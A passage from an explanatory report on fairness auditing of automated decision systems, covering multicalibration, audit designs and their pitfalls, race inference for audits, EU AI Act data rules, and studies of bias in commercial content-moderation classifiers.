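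*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that Meta uses in hundreds of models. Developers list the features they want to protect but don't have to define the subgroups. The method trains a set of decision trees to correct the original scores. The trees take those scores as an extra input, so they can find regions where particular scores are wrong. The method then repeats this on the corrected scores until the results on held-out data stop improving. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. The deployment results are about predictive performance, so they show that multicalibration is practical at scale but not how much it reduced harm to any group.

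#### What it can and cannot repair

Multicalibration can repair the harm from a coarse proxy if the data also contain more informative attributes. In the district example, the algorithm reduces group B's false positive rate from 30% to 6.25%, although it doesn't target error rates. It can't do this if the office never obtains the individual records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the available attributes may be too limited to identify a group's qualified members, and that there may be too few past cases from the group to learn from.

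Calibration can't correct a wrong target, because it fits the scores to whatever label the developer supplies. The health tool was already close to calibrated for cost. Black and white patients with the same score differed in cost by about 3% at the median score and 4% among the highest-scoring patients. Full calibration by race would have closed that gap, but Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients at the cut-off.

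Multicalibration can make discrimination worse when labels are selective. Consider the model that gave everyone with incomplete paperwork a score of 0.24. If the records showed more fraud among these people in group A than in group B, the algorithm would raise group A's score to 0.32 and lower group B's to 0.16, and the office would start to investigate only group A. With more subgroups, the algorithm has more opportunities to copy such patterns from the records.

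#### Equal error rates for subgroups

Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a different form of subgroup fairness at about the same time, which also covers a large collection of subgroups but requires error-rate balance or demographic parity within them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object that this can penalise accurate predictions. In an example they take from earlier work, the strongest students in one population apply to study engineering, while the strongest in another apply to study business. A fair prediction of success could be balanced overall, but forcing balance among the applicants to each subject would be unfair to qualified people in both populations.

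Multicalibration does not remove such differences in error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They would accept a genetic test with a higher false positive rate for Ashkenazi Jews, but would require the model to distinguish between people within each population instead of relying on ancestry alone. People who think error rates matter in themselves will not find this sufficient.

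### Telling the causes apart

An auditor should check the label before asking for better features, because more information helps a model to reproduce a flawed label more faithfully. The following test separates the three causes:

1. **Measure the real outcome.** Draw a random sample from each group, including people with low scores, and measure what the decision is supposed to depend on as directly as possible. Then repeat the calibration test with this outcome. If the scores now mean different things in different groups, the label is at fault. In the paperwork example, group A's score of 0.32 and group B's score of 0.16 would both correspond to a true fraud rate of 40%.
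2. **Complete the original label.** Record the original label for everyone in the sample too. If the groups' scores are also miscalibrated against the completed label, its earlier gaps caused the problem. If they still look calibrated, the label measures the wrong thing. The hospital already had a cost for every patient, so completing its records would not have revealed the racial gap in health.
3. **Add information.** If the label is sound, collect more features for the group with more false positives and see whether people who share a score separate into higher and lower risks. The 400 people in group B with a score of 0.4 would split into 0.75 and 0.05.

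If the new features make no difference, the group may be inherently harder to predict, its risks may be distributed differently, or the model may have had too few training examples from the group. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a measure of bias in health data based on a learning curve, which tracks a model's performance as its training data grow. If performance on group B is still improving once all the available data have been used, collecting more cases may help. If it has levelled off, the office needs different features.

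## What a fairness audit can and cannot detect

A fairness audit compares how a system treats different groups while holding something else constant. An auditor can compare people with the same true outcome, people with the same score, or two copies of one record that differ only in a sign of group membership. What the auditor holds constant determines which faults the audit can detect.

An auditor's access also limits which tests are possible. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial moderation services that offer only black-box access, where outsiders can submit text and see the result but can't inspect the model. This is enough to measure error rates or run a substitution test. To check claims that a benefits office didn't investigate, an auditor needs the office's cooperation.

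### Five audit designs

#### Error rates on labelled cases

The auditor runs cases with recorded outcomes through the system and calculates each group's false positive and false negative rates. These rates are accurate only if the outcomes were recorded correctly and the cases resemble those the system is used on.

This design detects the harm from a coarse proxy, such as the benefits office's use of districts for group B, but not its cause, because different distributions of risk could produce the same gap. The auditor also needs both the false positive and false negative rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the office would investigate nobody in group B, and only the false negative rate of 100% would show that the model could not identify fraud in that group.

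If the label measures the wrong thing or is missing for many people, the error rates inherit the flaw.

#### Calibration curves

A calibration curve plots the share of cases that are truly positive against the score, with one line per group. If the lines differ, the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups. This comparison is reliable only if the labels are correct and the auditor has outcomes for a representative sample of people at each score.

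Calibration curves do not reveal coarse proxies. The district scores, for example, were calibrated in both groups. The curves also do not reveal that a model predicts the wrong target unless the auditor plots its scores against a better outcome, such as health instead of cost. With selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for some cases, the curves can hide a real problem or show one that doesn't exist.

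Auditors usually put similar scores into bins to have enough cases in each, but this can make calibration appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. Suppose an auditor of the reported posts put all scores under 0.5 into one bin, where 20% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's break the rules. Every score is accurate, and the rates differ only because group A's scores in the bin are higher on average. Plotting each group's share of rule-breaking posts against its own average score in the bin avoids the mistake.

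#### Substitution tests

A substitution test changes only the words in an input that indicate group membership, such as a name or the word for a religion, and compares the outputs to estimate how much those words affect them. It needs no labels because the two outputs should be the same, whatever the correct answer is.

The test assumes that the change leaves everything else relevant the same, which is often doubtful for text. A slur may be abusive from an outsider but harmless when group members use it about themselves, so changing the apparent author can change the correct classification.

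A substitution test also covers only the signs of group membership that the auditor thinks to change. If an auditor changed the stated race of the applicants in the redlining example but left their postcodes alone, the bank would pass. But the test can detect some effects of selective labels that a calibration curve misses. Suppose the model trained on incomplete fraud records recognises group A by surname. Changing the surname of a claimant with incomplete paperwork would lower the score from 0.32 to 0.16, below the threshold. The auditor would learn that the model treats the groups differently, but not that both scores are too low.

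#### Random checks of unflagged cases

Auditors can estimate how many positives the system misses by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. The estimate is sound if investigators recognise positives equally well in every group.

In the example with selective labels, the office flags 200 people in group A, of whom 80 commit fraud, and nobody in group B. Suppose an auditor checks 200 unflagged people from each group:

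| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged claimants | 800 | 1,000 |
| Frauds the scores predict in 200 checks | 4 | 8 |
| Frauds the auditor can expect to find | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds among all unflagged claimants | 20 | 100 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 100% |

The scores are nearly right for the unflagged people in group A but predict less than half the fraud in group B, which exposes the gap in the records. The drawback is that about 375 honest people undergo a check. The design won't reveal that the target is wrong if investigators repeat the original mistake, for example by recording every overpayment as fraud when many were the office's own errors.

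#### Fresh labelling

An auditor who doubts the labels can have independent reviewers judge the same cases without seeing the original verdicts. The auditor then measures how often the new labels differ from the old ones in each group. In the misread slang example, reviewers who understood the slang would overturn 100 of the verdicts against one group's posts and none against the other's.

This works only if the reviewers don't share the moderators' mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes affect human moderators' judgements and that models can learn the resulting errors. Automated reviewers have a similar problem. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of language models, used two models from different families as judges. The judges gave similar refusal rates for harmless requests but substantially different rates of harmful answers.

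The table shows which of the three faults each design can find.

| Design | Can it find a coarse proxy? | Can it find a wrong target? | Can it find selective labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates on existing labels | It finds a gap but not the cause | No | Not reliably |
| Calibration curves on existing labels | No | No | No, and it may raise a false alarm |
| Substitution test | Only if the auditor changes the proxy | No | Only if the model uses the sign that the auditor changes |
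| Random checks of unflagged cases | Only if it leads to more missed positives | Only if investigators record the right outcome | Yes |
| Fresh labelling | Only with better features or a comparison of error rates | Yes, if reviewers judge the right outcome | Yes, if the sample includes unlabelled cases |

### How a sound design can still mislead

#### Balanced test sets

Many test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which makes both kinds of error easy to measure. Error rates remain valid on these sets because each is calculated from only the positive or only the negative cases. Precision and calibration depend on the base rate, so balancing the test set makes their measured values invalid.

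Suppose an auditor tests the moderation model on 500 rule-breaking and 500 harmless posts from each group. Group A's base rate is already 50%, so the model's precision for that group remains 80%. In group B, the model flags 400 of the rule-breaking posts and 25 (5%) of the harmless ones, so its precision appears to be 94%, although it is 80% in real use. The scores also appear to understate group B's risk, since 94% of its sampled posts with a score of 0.8 break the rules, as do 17% of those with a score of 0.05.

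An auditor who knows the real base rate p can recover the real precision from the two error rates:

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR].

For group B, this is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%.

#### Different mixes of hard cases

A group can have a higher refusal or removal rate because more of its test cases deserve one. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating the refusal rate each group would have if its prompts contained the same share of toxic ones as the whole test set:

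adjusted refusal rate = Σ P(refusal | group, type) × P(type),

where the type is either toxic or harmless. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 20% of those about another are, the overall refusal rates are 56% and 22%. With 40% toxic prompts for both, each rate is 39%. In their own data the correction was much smaller. The largest difference between an observed and an adjusted rate that Al Hasan and Biswas report is 2.16 percentage points.

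This adjustment doesn't make the harmless prompts equally difficult. Suppose a moderation model wrongly removes 1% of ordinary harmless posts and 40% of those that quote abuse to answer it. If such replies make up 10% of one group's harmless posts and 2% of another's, the false positive rates are 4.9% and 1.8%. Comparing the groups separately on ordinary posts and on replies would make this gap disappear, but people who often have to answer abuse would still lose more of their posts. An auditor should therefore report the rates both with and without the adjustment.

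#### Small groups

Suppose an auditor finds that a platform removed 15 of 100 harmless posts from a small group. The estimated false positive rate is 15%, and its standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 100) = 0.036.

The small group's estimated false positive rate is 15%, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 8% to 22%. If the platform removed 200 of 2,000 harmless posts from a larger group, that group's rate is 10%, with an interval from 8.7% to 11.3%. The interval for the five-point gap runs from about −2 to 12 points. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and also with a false positive rate in the small group twice as high as in the larger one.

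The relevant sample size is the number of harmless posts, not the total number audited. To estimate a removal rate of 15% to within two percentage points, the auditor would need about 1,225 harmless posts from the small group. Even if the platform removed none of 30 harmless posts, the true rate could still be about 10%.

Random checks for rare outcomes have the same problem. Five frauds in 200 checks are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%.

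#### Whose group?

In fraud detection, the relevant group is usually the one to which the person being judged belongs. In text classification, it may be the author's group or the group the text mentions. Hartmann and colleagues connect both to moderation errors. Wrongly removing posts in African-American English silences their authors, and leaving up hate speech against gay people harms its targets.

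Audit results for posts that mention a group don't carry over to posts written by its members, or the reverse. Suppose a model wrongly removes 20% of harmless posts that mention a religion and 2% of other harmless posts. If members of the religion mention it in 10% of their harmless posts and everyone else does so in 1%, the false positive rate is 3.8% for members' posts and 2.2% for everyone else's. The rate is ten times as high for posts that mention the religion as for those that don't, but less than twice as high for members as for other authors. Conversely, a model that penalises posts written in a dialect could treat posts that mention the dialect's speakers fairly.

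Al Hasan and Biswas compare prompts that mention different groups. Their results show whether a model refuses harmless requests about Jewish people more often than those about other groups, but not whether it refuses Jewish users more often than other users.

### When the protected attribute is missing

All these comparisons except the substitution test require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Many organisations don't record this, so auditors in the United States often infer race from names and addresses.

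The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of people with a surname who belong to each race, and updates it with the places where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / total,

where the total adds up the same product for every race. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If a district is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents, the probability that someone there with this surname is Black is 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%.

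The formula assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives with the same surname often live near each other. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that the method's accuracy varies with age and that its six categories are narrow. Even so, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) reports that researchers have generally found the probabilities accurate and well calibrated.

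#### How inference distorts the gap

Accurate probabilities of group membership can still give a wrong estimate of unfairness. Suppose the true false positive rates are 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The auditor's inferred group A contains 10% members of B, and the inferred group B contains 20% members of A. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the measured rates are 12% for A and 26% for B, and the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 14. Xin and colleagues prove a more general version for regressions, in which each inferred group's estimate is a weighted mixture of the true groups' values.

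The mistakes are rarely random, so the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose two-thirds of group B live in segregated districts and have a false positive rate of 40%. The other third live in mixed districts, where both groups have a rate of 10%. An auditor who infers group from district alone would count the second set as members of A. The measured rates would be 40% for B and 10% for A, a gap of 30 points instead of 20. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which the estimated gap is too large or too small. The estimate also depends heavily on arbitrary choices, such as how probable a race must be before the auditor assigns someone to it.

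The standard estimate is unbiased if race makes no further difference to the outcome once the auditor accounts for surname, place and the other recorded characteristics. This is an awkward assumption for an audit that may be meant to find out whether race makes a difference. A correction called BIRDiE instead assumes that surname makes no further difference once race, place and the other characteristics are known. This second assumption is more plausible when the system never sees people's names. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) calculates the range of gaps compatible with the data, because names and addresses alone generally can't determine a single figure.

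#### Legal limits on collecting the data

US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where the law requires lenders to record it. Xin and colleagues describe how regulators relied on inferred race in a series of car-loan cases, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether these estimates were reliable enough for cases with such serious consequences. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers also provide for the use of inferred race.

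The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so auditors face fewer obstacles when they compare groups by these attributes.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended the exception to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies this on the grounds that deployers can also introduce bias and that tools outside the high-risk category can restrict people's access to public services.

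An organisation may use special-category data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access.
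- It doesn't give other parties access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed these data.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties makes it hard for an outside auditor to work directly with the records. The deletion rule also makes it harder to repeat an audit on the same people.

Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require the newly included organisations to do it. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Until then, these providers can use the exception to prepare.

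The exception is controversial. The EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi criticises the final law for weakening or complicating the protection of special-category data. But without such data, an organisation has to infer who belongs to some groups or leave those groups out of its audit.

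### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

Even with perfect labels and complete data, an audit can make only a limited number of comparisons, so it can miss differences between groups. For example, two groups can have the same average score but different flag rates. An auditor could also compare flag rates at one threshold, but with enough possible scores, two groups could match on both measures and still have different score distributions.

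Matsui Smola and Smola proved in May 2026 that this problem affects every finite checklist. Their theorem assumes that the two groups' data have different distributions, which is almost always true of real groups. Unlike the classical impossibility theorems, it applies even when base rates are equal.

The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction, and the groups pass if the result is zero. If they pass every criterion on the list, the vector is perpendicular to all those directions. But because the groups differ, the vector has nonzero length, so they will fail a criterion that measures along the vector itself.

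Calibration sets a condition for every possible score, but it depends only on scores and outcomes. Two groups can have the same base rate, score distribution and error rates at every threshold and still differ in their features. This is why an audit of scores and outcomes alone could not detect the bank's redlining.

#### What a checklist can still establish

Checklists can still be useful despite the theorem. If the data can take only a fixed number of values, a suitable finite list can establish that the groups' distributions are identical. If the auditor cares only about a limited class of criteria, a finite list may cover them all. For example, if every feature has the same average in both groups, so does any score that is a weighted sum of the features.

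A checklist can also limit the size of the remaining difference. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the best criteria for this purpose measure the directions in which the pooled data vary most. As the auditor adds more of these criteria, the largest difference that can remain undetected shrinks. In the COMPAS data, the remainder was too small to measure after two. But these criteria are mathematical combinations of features, while auditors usually report error rates or flag rates, so passing the usual tests does not provide the same guarantee.

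Matsui Smola and Smola call the remaining difference "residual unfairness", which is stronger than the proof supports, though they acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. Two groups of claimants might differ only in the time of day they apply, which would violate some criterion without harming anyone. The theorem is a good reason not to issue a certificate of fairness, but it doesn't prove that every system is unfair.

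### Audits that begin after the objective is set

Ragnedda and Ruiu criticise audits that begin only after an institution has chosen what its system should predict. Such an audit may approve an unequal policy because the model applies it consistently. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target and then gains unearned authority when the system passes an audit. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

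Statistical audits can detect more here than this criticism suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues used a statistical comparison to show that the health tool had the wrong target. An auditor can also measure some of the burdens that Ragnedda and Ruiu want to include, such as the delays and appeals that a fraud system imposes on honest claimants.

Comparing groups cannot settle whether a benefits office should use a fraud model at all, or how many honest people it may investigate for each fraud it finds. A model could make equally few errors in every group and still be used to enforce a needlessly harsh policy. Someone with the authority to change or reject the objective has to answer those questions, preferably before the office buys the system.

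The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it may harm. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that the Act encourages involving affected people only "where appropriate". The 2026 amendments kept the assessment but let deployers refer to their data protection assessments for parts of it. EDRi warns that this could reduce a fundamental rights review to a data protection review.

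## Audits of content moderation

Google, Amazon, OpenAI and other companies run moderation services that score any text a website sends them, so outside researchers can test the services without the companies' help. Audits of these and similar classifiers have found two proxies. The first is words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". These words occur often in abuse, so a model can learn to treat them as evidence of abuse wherever they appear, which raises the scores of posts about the group. The second is the author's dialect. A model can learn to score a group's ordinary speech as offensive, which raises the scores of posts by its members.

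### Words that name a group

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, the Google sister company behind Perspective, a free and widely used moderation service. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

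The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, about 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A model that used only this word would give every comment containing it a score of 0.58. That score would be calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model would flag every harmless comment that contained the word. Scoring benefit claimants by their district alone has the same fault. The classifier could in principle take context into account, but Dixon and colleagues argue that its training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn the difference.

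One audit used 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into harmless templates such as "I am a ..." and abusive ones such as "I hate all ...". The false positive rate varied widely from term to term. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. The names of individuals can also affect scores. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports toxicity scores of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna".

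### Dialect and the annotators

A post can also get a high score without mentioning any group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to train classifiers. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, the correlation between this probability and the label "offensive" was 0.42.

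A classifier trained on annotators' labels misclassified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white authors. It made the opposite error more often for the white-aligned tweets, classifying as harmless 7.9% of those that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

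The gap was smaller when Sap and colleagues compared users by the race they had reported in a survey. On average, the classifier gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. Many African Americans don't use the dialect in every tweet, so an error rate for the dialect overstates the effect on the group as a whole.

These false positive rates probably understate how often classifiers wrongly flag tweets in the dialect, because a wrong flag counts as correct if the annotators misread the tweet in the same way.

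Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators misread the dialect. They asked workers to judge 1,351 tweets and told some workers which dialect each tweet was in. Workers without this information said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who knew the dialect, and to 30.1% among those encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Part of this drop may come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white. Still, the words were the same in each condition, so the labels depended on what annotators knew about the author.

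Perspective's annotators saw only the text they labeled. The service gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial services still had these faults in 2024. They sent over five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The texts came from four data sets:

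- Civil Comments contains long online comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced it as a collection of nearly two million comments labelled by people.
- HateXplain contains short texts, many of them openly hateful.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus concentrates on stereotypes and implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or threats.
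- ToxiGen also contains implicit hate speech, much of it written by a language model.

#### Error rates

The first experiment compared the services' decisions with the data sets' labels. The table gives false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR) for three of the data sets.

| Service | ToxiGen FPR | ToxiGen FNR | Civil Comments FPR | Civil Comments FNR | HateXplain FPR | HateXplain FNR |
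|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's false negative rate on ToxiGen should be treated with caution. Half the texts were hateful, so the 70.3% accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues also report would imply a rate of about 54%.

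On the ToxiGen dataset, Perspective wrongly flagged almost no harmless texts but missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. Google's service wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless texts and missed more than a third of the hateful ones. A randomly chosen hateful text had an 83% chance of getting a higher Perspective score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate but also produced more false positives. For Google's service the chance was only 65%, so no threshold would have worked well.

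Perspective did best on the Civil Comments data set, which Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, published. Hartmann and colleagues note that its scores were much less accurate on the other data sets, which is a reason to distrust a developer's results on its own data.

Results for some groups were more extreme than the averages. The ToxiGen dataset included 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It separated hateful from harmless texts about Jewish people no better than chance.

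#### Substituted words

Higher error rates for one group might reflect harder texts or bad labels, so Hartmann and colleagues also ran a substitution test. They paired each of 34 neutral terms for minority groups with a term for the corresponding majority, and used these terms in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

Most minority terms raised the scores. The increase was most consistent for terms referring to LGBTQIA+ people, and appeared in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Sentences about Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences about white people. The substitutions changed the scores from OpenAI's service the least.

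Google's service did not react strongly to Muslim identity terms, despite its many errors on texts about Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam", which the substitutions left unchanged, may have caused those errors.

#### Words behind the errors

The third experiment hid different combinations of words and recorded how the score changed, to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. Words such as "gay", "jews", "muslim" and "hindu" were among the main contributors to false positives. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential words were identity terms. When the services missed hate speech, friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had often lowered the score.

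Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the false positives were neutral texts that scored higher only because they named a group. Another 6% to 9% were replies that challenged abuse. The two researchers disagreed with some of the labels, judging that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful.

#### Changes since 2024

Hartmann and colleagues sent their queries between March and August 2024. Companies can change these models without notice, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full audit on later versions. There is little time left to repeat it for Perspective, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will remain active only until 31 December 2026.

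Fasching and Lelkes (2025) came closest to a re-test in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They gave 1.3 million artificial, mostly hateful sentences about 125 groups to Perspective, newer moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models. The same attacks on Christians averaged 0.97 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 on Perspective. Across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.82, compared with 0.56 for attacks based on education. The systems' scores don't all measure the same thing, so these gaps don't show how many posts each would remove.

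AI systems also still differ in how they treat reclaimed slurs. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, published by the Annenberg School for Communication at the researchers' university, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. The models tested date from 2024 and have had several successors.

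### When hate speech is rare

Half the texts in Hartmann and colleagues' data sets are hateful, a far higher share than on a real platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on a record of all public tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's policy and found that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful.

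Suppose a classifier had the error rates that Perspective achieved on Civil Comments, flagging 3.3% of harmless posts and missing 20.9% of hateful ones. Of 100,000 tweets, 290 would be hateful. The classifier would correctly flag 229 of these and wrongly flag 3,290 of the other 99,710, so its precision would be

229 / (229 + 3,290) = 6.5%.

The same error rates give a precision of 96% on a test set where half the posts are hateful. To reach even 50% precision on Twitter, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate to 0.23% without missing more hateful posts.

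The rarity of violations also makes flag rates more informative about fairness. In this example the classifier flags 3.5% of all tweets, and hateful tweets account for only 0.2 percentage points of that. For it to flag 7% of another group's tweets at the same error rates, that group would have to post hate about 17 times as often. When violations are this rare, demographic parity and equal false positive rates are almost the same test, and an auditor can compare groups' flag rates without labels.

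#### What fills the flagged set

Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which any model had high precision and also caught a high share of the hate. GPT-5.1, which they asked for a yes or no answer, caught much of the hate but with very low precision.

The most common mistake was to flag tweets that were profane or insulting but did not attack a protected group, which Twitter's policy allowed. These made up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores. Other mistakes involved tweets that quoted hate speech or depended on context. The study did not compare dialects, but Sap and colleagues' results suggest that many harmless tweets in African American English would be among these apparently offensive posts.

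### Unequal protection across languages

A classifier's usefulness also depends on the language people write in. Tonneau and colleagues report average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A random ranking would score roughly the base rate. The table gives the results for Perspective, which was the best publicly available supervised model in every language.

| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Average precision |
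|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

Part of the difference comes from base rates, since high precision is easier to reach where hate is more common. French had three times as many hateful tweets as English. But Turkish had nearly as many as French and by far the worst result, so base rates can't explain why Turkish speakers would get so little protection.

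Staffing widens the gap between languages. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators review the tweets with the highest scores. With the numbers of moderators the company reported in 2023, the system would have meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Twitter's actual enforcement was poor everywhere. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including some that users had probably deleted themselves. After adjustment for other characteristics of the tweets and the users who posted them, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points more likely. The researchers found no clear difference in removal between languages, but they had so few hateful tweets in each language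 that they could have missed a gap of more than 15 points.

### Silenced speakers and unprotected targets

False positives silence speakers and false negatives leave targets unprotected, and both can harm the same group. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services they audited too often flagged text containing the word "gay" and also missed implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people.

A model that relies on a group's name to detect abuse can both remove harmless posts and miss abusive ones. Suppose 1,000 posts concern one group, and 100 of them are abusive. Of the abusive posts, 40 name the group and 60 use code words. Half of the 900 harmless posts also name it. A model that flags every post containing the name would remove 450 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 50%, and miss 60 abusive ones, a false negative rate of 60%. Many of the harmless posts removed would be by members of the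 group writing about their own lives.

Other groups suffer mainly from missed hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often failed to detect it when it targeted disabled, Asian or Latino people. Making a service more lenient towards every post that mentions a minority would protect these groups even less.

### Remedies

#### More harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues added to the training data 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the identity terms most over-represented in toxic comments. This reduced the differences between terms' false positive rates by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages did not help. The classifier still separated toxic comments from harmless ones about as well as before. The method takes little effort, but it works only for terms that the developers think to list, and large differences remained. Hartmann and colleagues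 were surprised to find such a well-known fault still present in commercial services.

#### Context

Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on giving models information about the sender, the target and the topic of the discussion. An experiment by Sap and colleagues supports this for human annotators, who called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the dialect.

It's unclear whether models would use information about a speaker's ethnicity well. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that language models sometimes changed their verdict on whether a text was hateful. Verdicts changed more often for some ethnicities than for others, though larger models were more stable. Some changes may be right, since a reclaimed slur means something different when a member of the group uses it. But a model given the speaker's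 ethnicity can also apply a double standard directly, and a platform would have to collect or infer the ethnicity of millions of users.

#### Separate thresholds

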